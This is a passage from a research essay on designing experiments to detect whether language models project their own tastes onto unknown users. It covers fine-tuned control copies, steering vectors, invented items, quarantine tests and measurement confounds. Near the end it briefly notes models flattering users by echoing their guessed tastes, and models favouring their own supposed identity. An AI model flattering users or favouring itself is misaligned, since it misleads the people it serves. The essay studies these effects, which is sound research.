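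A projected taste that every model shares would escape the regression altogether. For that case, a different measure shows where the attribution lies between the population's rate and the model's own choice. If 10 per cent of people prefer the vegetarian dinner, a model picks it 90 per cent of the time, and it puts the user's chance at 30 per cent, then the attribution lies a quarter of the way towards the model's choice:

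(0.3 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.25

A model that simply overestimated the number of vegetarians would produce the same figure, so this measure is weaker evidence than a slope.

### Training a new taste into a model

Researchers can get closer to a cause by training a preference into a model themselves. They would train one copy of the model on thousands of examples in which the assistant chooses curry for itself, and a control copy on the same examples, except that a third person, Ana, makes the choice. Curry would appear equally often in both sets of examples, but only the first copy should learn to prefer it.

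Suppose that before training the model chose curry 20 per cent of the time and put an unknown user's chance of preferring it at 30 per cent. After training, the first copy chooses curry 90 per cent of the time and gives the user a 51 per cent chance. The control copy still chooses it 20 per cent of the time and gives the user 37 per cent. The effect of the taste is the difference between the two changes:

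(0.51 − 0.30) − (0.37 − 0.30) = 0.14

Dividing this by the change of 0.7 in the model's own choices again gives a slope of 0.20. The other seven points, which also appear in the control, came from reading so much about people choosing curry. If the default is a base rate, a stereotype or a general assumption, the first copy should move no further than the control.

The first copy may have learned to answer "curry" whenever the subject is dinner. To check for this, researchers could train on named dishes and then ask which of two restaurants the user would prefer, given only their menus. They should also check that the control copy's own choices haven't changed, since a model might adopt Ana's taste as its own.

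Several studies have done the training without asking the last question. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on choices by 100 characters, each with random preferences. Macbeth, for example, chose between flats using fixed weights for ceiling height, natural light and three other features. The training examples included the choices but not the weights. After training, the weights behind GPT-4o's choices for the characters correlated with the intended weights at 0.84. In separate conversations, the researchers asked GPT-4o how heavily it was weighing each feature, and its answers correlated at 0.54 with the weights it actually used. The untrained model's answers correlated at only 0.10, so common sense about flats can't explain the result.

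This is close to the control condition, because the tastes belong to characters the model plays. To complete the design, researchers would train the assistant to use the same weights in its own choices, then ask both versions to pick a flat for a user who has said nothing about flats.

Researchers should also test the model more than once during training. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the character experiment with open models, using adapters (small sets of extra weights added to a network). At an early checkpoint, the choices of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model correlated at 0.82 with the intended preferences, but its reports correlated with its choices at only about 0.25. Later in training, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although the training never included reports. A new preference might likewise affect a model's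 choices well before it affects what the model says about users, so a single early test could miss projection.

Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, came close to testing projection with a much smaller intervention. They trained Gemma 2 9B to prefer risky gambles by changing a single layer, then asked it questions such as "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" All its answers on the test questions fitted the new behaviour. Adding one fixed pattern to the original model's activations worked equally well. But all the questions were about the model. Asking it whether this user would prefer risk or safety would have tested projection.

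Steering of this kind takes less compute than training and can have large effects. In *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), a model that could share $100 gave away $15 on average, and up to $55 when the researchers steered it towards altruism. But strong steering away from altruism also increased some offers, and at high strengths the model's reasoning sometimes didn't match its final choice.

Steering may also change more than the preference it targets. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) found that instructions to take risks affected behaviour largely through cues about quantity, such as choosing larger amounts. A model steered towards larger numbers would give away more money and also predict that the user would give away more, without projecting its own preference onto the user. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language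 Models* (2026) includes a useful placebo test for this. The test applied the paper's generosity vector to three trick questions that need a numerical answer but involve nobody else, and the answers barely changed.

A similar problem arises with gambling. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) also applied its steering vectors while Gemma rated how risky it is to cheat on an exam or forge a signature. If steering made such acts seem safer, the model could predict bolder behaviour from everyone because its beliefs about the world had changed.

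Steering is less suitable for the control copy. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), steering matched or beat prompting for personality traits, but it scored 51 to prompting's 89 for imitating public figures. A control that steered a model towards a named person's tastes would probably fail for reasons unrelated to projection.

### Items that nobody has heard of

A model can't use a base rate it has never come across, so researchers could invent two drinks, velm and torrin. They could then train half the copies of a model to choose velm and the other half to choose torrin. A copy relying on a base rate would give a user an even chance of preferring either drink, while a copy projecting its own preference would attribute its favourite to the user. The name "velm" may have nicer associations, but with equal numbers of copies trained on each drink, this would affect both halves alike and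 cancel out.

Even when an item is invented, a model has one good reason to consult its own taste. Models get most of their tastes from human text, so a model that could detect its preference for velm, but not the training behind it, might reasonably conclude that people who write about velm like it. That would still be projection, because the attribution depends on the model's taste, but it wouldn't be a mistake. Researchers could remove this reason by telling the model that they had chosen its favourite by tossing a coin. If the model still attributed its favourite to users, it would be projecting a taste that it had been told was no evidence of what anyone likes.

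They could then add a base rate, for example by showing the model ten strangers' orders, eight of them for torrin. Listing individual orders would be safer than giving a percentage, because some models give answers too close to any figure in the prompt. A model that used the orders properly would attribute a preference for torrin to the user, whichever drink the model itself had learned to choose.

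### Revealing facts one at a time

In a fourth design, the user reveals facts gradually and the model gives a probability after each one. This helps distinguish a strong default from slow revision. Some of the facts should set the user apart from the model. If the model projects its own taste onto the user, that taste should affect its answers less as these differences accumulate.

Telling a model "my taste in food is the opposite of yours" would lower the slope of its predictions on its own choices whether or not it projects. A model that doesn't project but would choose curry itself could still infer that this user wouldn't, so its slope would go from zero to below zero. With projection, the slope would start above zero and then fall. The slope before the statement is therefore the evidence of projection, and a negative slope afterwards shows only that the model interpreted the statement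 correctly. Less direct differences, such as a user who can't stand the way chatbots write, would better test whether a general impression of dissimilarity reduces projection.

Any message can change a model's answers, whatever it contains. Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs (2026), in *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, measured nine biases, such as underestimating how long a project will take, in eight models. The models made each decision with no earlier message from the user, after a neutral message, and after a message that showed biased thinking. This allowed the researchers to separate two effects:

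total effect = (neutral message − no message) + (biased message − neutral message)

The neutral message alone changed the measured bias significantly in all eight models. It raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 0.350 to 0.436 and lowered Claude 3.5 Haiku's from 0.393 to 0.293. For GPT-4o, the neutral message added 0.019 and the biased content subtracted 0.020, so without the neutral condition, the message would have appeared to have no effect.

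An experiment on unknown users should pair every revealing fact about a user with an irrelevant one of similar length. If a remark about the weather changes the attributed preference as much as a remark about chatbots does, the model isn't responding to dissimilarity.

### Changing whose preference it is

Researchers could also ask the model what the user, a stranger, another AI and a well-known person would each choose for the same item. If the model projects its own taste, that taste should affect its guesses about the user and the stranger about equally. It should affect its guess about the well-known person much less, because the training text contains evidence about that person. An invented name such as Maria would be less useful because it could prompt a stereotype.

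Comparing what the model orders for a user with what it predicts a stranger would choose also helps distinguish projection from value leakage, because the prediction doesn't affect what anyone eats. If the model's own taste affects the order but not the prediction, leakage is the more likely explanation.

He and colleagues ran a version of this with people. Participants in the first experiment predicted GPT-4o's choices, and 300 new participants in the second predicted other people's. Averaged over the nine problems, the coefficient for the AI was 0.87 times the one for people. Participants therefore projected onto a chatbot nearly as much as onto other people, although the two groups took part eight months apart.

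Nakayashiki and Watanabe ran a similar experiment on models. On 79 documents, they changed the instruction from ranking sentences by importance to predicting which ones a reader would mark. If the model had used its own ranking as the prediction, its two selections should have agreed about as well as two selections under the same instruction. A paraphrase of the instruction kept 91 per cent of that agreement, while the new goal kept only 39 per cent. So the model did not assume that readers would choose the same sentences it did. Its predictions also matched real readers slightly less well (0.023) than its own ranking did (0.030). Nakayashiki and Watanabe point out that the new instruction may just have made the model worse at selecting sentences.

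Predictions about another AI are the hardest to interpret, because a model that gives its own choice as the prediction will often be right. In *Looking Inward*, models predicted their own behavior better than other models did. But *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) reports that models predict similar models better, and that they had no advantage in predicting themselves once the researchers accounted for similarity. A slope for "another AI" should therefore be compared with how often the two systems actually choose alike. The question should also name the other system, because the model might otherwise assume that the other AI is a copy of itself.

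### Errors that separate simulation from theory

None of the designs so far can show how a model's taste affects its guess. Both simulation and a theory that includes the rule "people are like me" would produce a positive slope. The kinds of mistakes a model makes are more informative, as they were in the argument from error against simulation theory.

Experiments first need to establish whether a model's mistakes are egocentric. *Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested 103 models that can process images on a task whose right answer required a rotation of 180 degrees. It sorted their answers into correct, egocentric, confusable and random, and used control tasks to measure the component skills separately in 24 of the models. A similar experiment on preferences could have a model guess which of four dishes a real person had chosen. One dish would be the model's favourite,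 one the majority's, one the supposed favourite of the person's group, and one would have no special status. Wrong guesses of the fourth dish would show how often the model errs for no particular reason. Wrong guesses of the model's own favourite would be evidence of egocentric bias only if they were more common.

A model that makes no mistakes can't be sorted in this way. In *The Curse of Knowledge in Language Models*, Yongsatianchot (2026) repeated an experiment in which people's knowledge of where an object is biases their predictions about someone who doesn't know. GPT-5 showed no such bias, giving almost 100 per cent probability to the correct answer in every condition. This is evidence against quarantine failure for knowledge, at least in this task. But the story contained all the information GPT-5 needed. When the text doesn't include a user's taste, a model could still use its own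 taste instead.

Language models allow a more exact test of quarantine than people do, because researchers can start a new conversation that leaves the information out. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) had two models make yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. They compared the models' answers when told the person's race and gender with the answers of a fresh copy without those details. Then they asked the models what they would have decided without that information. The table gives the average distance from the fresh copy's answer, in log-odds.

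| Model | Race and gender included | Asked to imagine not knowing them |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.34 | 5.46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.85 | 9.24 |

Trying to set the information aside moved the answers further from the truth. Part of the change was a general shift towards "yes", so leaked information does not fully explain the failure.

The same method would work for users. A model would learn that a bus is cancelled, then predict what someone who hasn't heard will do. A fresh copy would make the same prediction without seeing the news, which gives the answer that perfect quarantine would produce. To test tastes, the model would choose its own dinner before guessing the user's, while the copy would only guess the user's. Compared with the copy's guess, a guess closer to the model's own choice would suggest a leak, and one further from it would suggest that the model was overcorrecting.

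A model's quirks could separate simulation from theory more sharply. When GPT-5.4 chose between two life stories without reasoning, it was far more sensitive than people to which story came first, and in the opposite direction. In an experiment that nobody seems to have tried, such a model would predict which of two dishes a user will order after reading a menu. If the model runs its own decision process, the menu's order should affect its prediction the same way it affects the model's own choices. If it applies a good theory of people, the prediction should show the weaker, human effect. The main confound is that the model also reads the menu, so the order could influence its answer directly. Describing the order in words, for instance by mentioning that the user read about the curry last, would reduce this risk.

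Researchers could also encourage simulation and see whether projection increases. Shinoda, Hojo and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Put Ourselves in Sally's Shoes*, made models begin their answers with "Let's put ourselves in A's shoes", where A is a character's name. This improved their answers about five kinds of mental state. If the phrase makes a model use its own preferences, it should raise the slope when A is a user with no known tastes. If it only draws attention to the facts about A, it should make no difference for a user about whom the model has no facts.

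The most direct test would be to look inside the network for a shared process. Atkinson and colleagues switched their adapters on gradually and calculated how much each part contributed to the model's output, once for choices and once for reports about those choices. (This method is called attribution patching, but "attribution" here has nothing to do with users.) They compared 32 pairs of adapters, each with one adapter that gave accurate reports and one that did not. The contributions to choices and to reports had an average similarity of 0.34 in the accurate adapters and 0.08 in the others, where 1 would mean an identical pattern. This fits the idea that accurate reports draw on the same representations as the choices.

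To test for simulation, researchers could compare how a model chooses for itself with how it guesses an unknown user's choice. High similarity alone would prove little, because both tasks involve reading about the same two dishes. The evidence would be stronger if the similarity were clearly higher than for a user who has described their tastes in detail, since the model has less need of its own preferences there. Even then, the model might be using a theory that includes the rule "people are like me" and reading its own taste from the same place. Removing the parts of the model used in both tasks would help, because under simulation this should disrupt the guess even when the prompt states that most people are unlike the model.

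### Measuring a taste and an attribution

All six designs depend on two measurements, and a flaw that affects both can look like projection. If a model tends to pick the first option, and curry comes first in both questions, its choice and its attribution will match for that reason alone. Weerasekara and colleagues reversed the options in a random half of their cases and corrected for the effect of order. A test of projection should vary the order independently in the two questions, so that a preference for the first option cannot make the answers correlate.

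Wording can create a similar link. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) reports large inconsistencies between preferences elicited from the same model in different ways, and recommends checking them against real people's judgements. Researchers should ask each question in several wordings and estimate the slope from pairs with different wordings. They also need probabilities instead of single answers, because a model that always picks curry can give the same single answer as one that picks it 51 per cent of the time. To get these, He and colleagues used the probabilities that GPT-4o gave to its possible first tokens. If a company doesn't reveal token probabilities, researchers have to sample many answers.

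Asking a model what a user wants may measure something other than the default behind its replies. In work on risk-taking, the activation directions that changed a model's descriptions of itself were distinct from those that changed its behaviour. The safest approach is to ask the model what the user wants in one conversation and have it act for the user in another.

*Doing Things with Words* (Lombardi and Lenci, 2025) used actions to measure what a model attributes to characters. In one story, someone asks "Can you open the window?" when the handle is broken. A listener who knows this should say that the window won't open, while one who doesn't should try to open it. GPT-4o mini chose the listener's next action from four options in five versions of the story, which varied what each character knew. It often chose an action that didn't fit the listener's beliefs. A similar experiment on preferences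 could ask the model to buy the user a ticket to one of two concerts. The tickets should cost the same, and a wrong choice should be equally bad either way, because otherwise a cautious model will choose the safer ticket whatever preference it attributes to the user.

Dropping refusals can distort the result. If a model declines to guess in 30 per cent of cases and guesses curry in 80 per cent of the rest, curry's share of all cases is between 56 per cent, if none of the missing answers were curry, and 86 per cent, if all of them were. Researchers can narrow this range by offering "no idea" as an answer in both questions, which also shows whether the model has a taste to project.

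A model that tends to agree with users may guess what a user likes and then claim to like it too, so its guess about the user would shape its own choice rather than the reverse. Experiments should therefore ask about the model's preference and the user's in separate conversations, with no user present when the model chooses for itself. Flattery is harder to exclude. GPT-4o's generosity with a user's tokens could come from a tendency to think well of whoever it is serving, and comparing it with the model's guess about a stranger would help detect that.

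The prompt can also determine whose taste counts as the model's own. Before every problem, He and colleagues told GPT-4o that it was "a powerful decision-making agent". *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) told models which system they were, sometimes falsely, and measured how often they favoured candidates or technologies associated with that supposed identity. An experiment should keep such instructions the same for both questions and repeat them with several personas. If a persona who loves curry makes the model attribute a love of curry to users, this would be a quick hint of projection, but the word "curry" in the prompt might have caused the effect. A control prompt that gives the same taste to the user's neighbour would help to separate these explanations.
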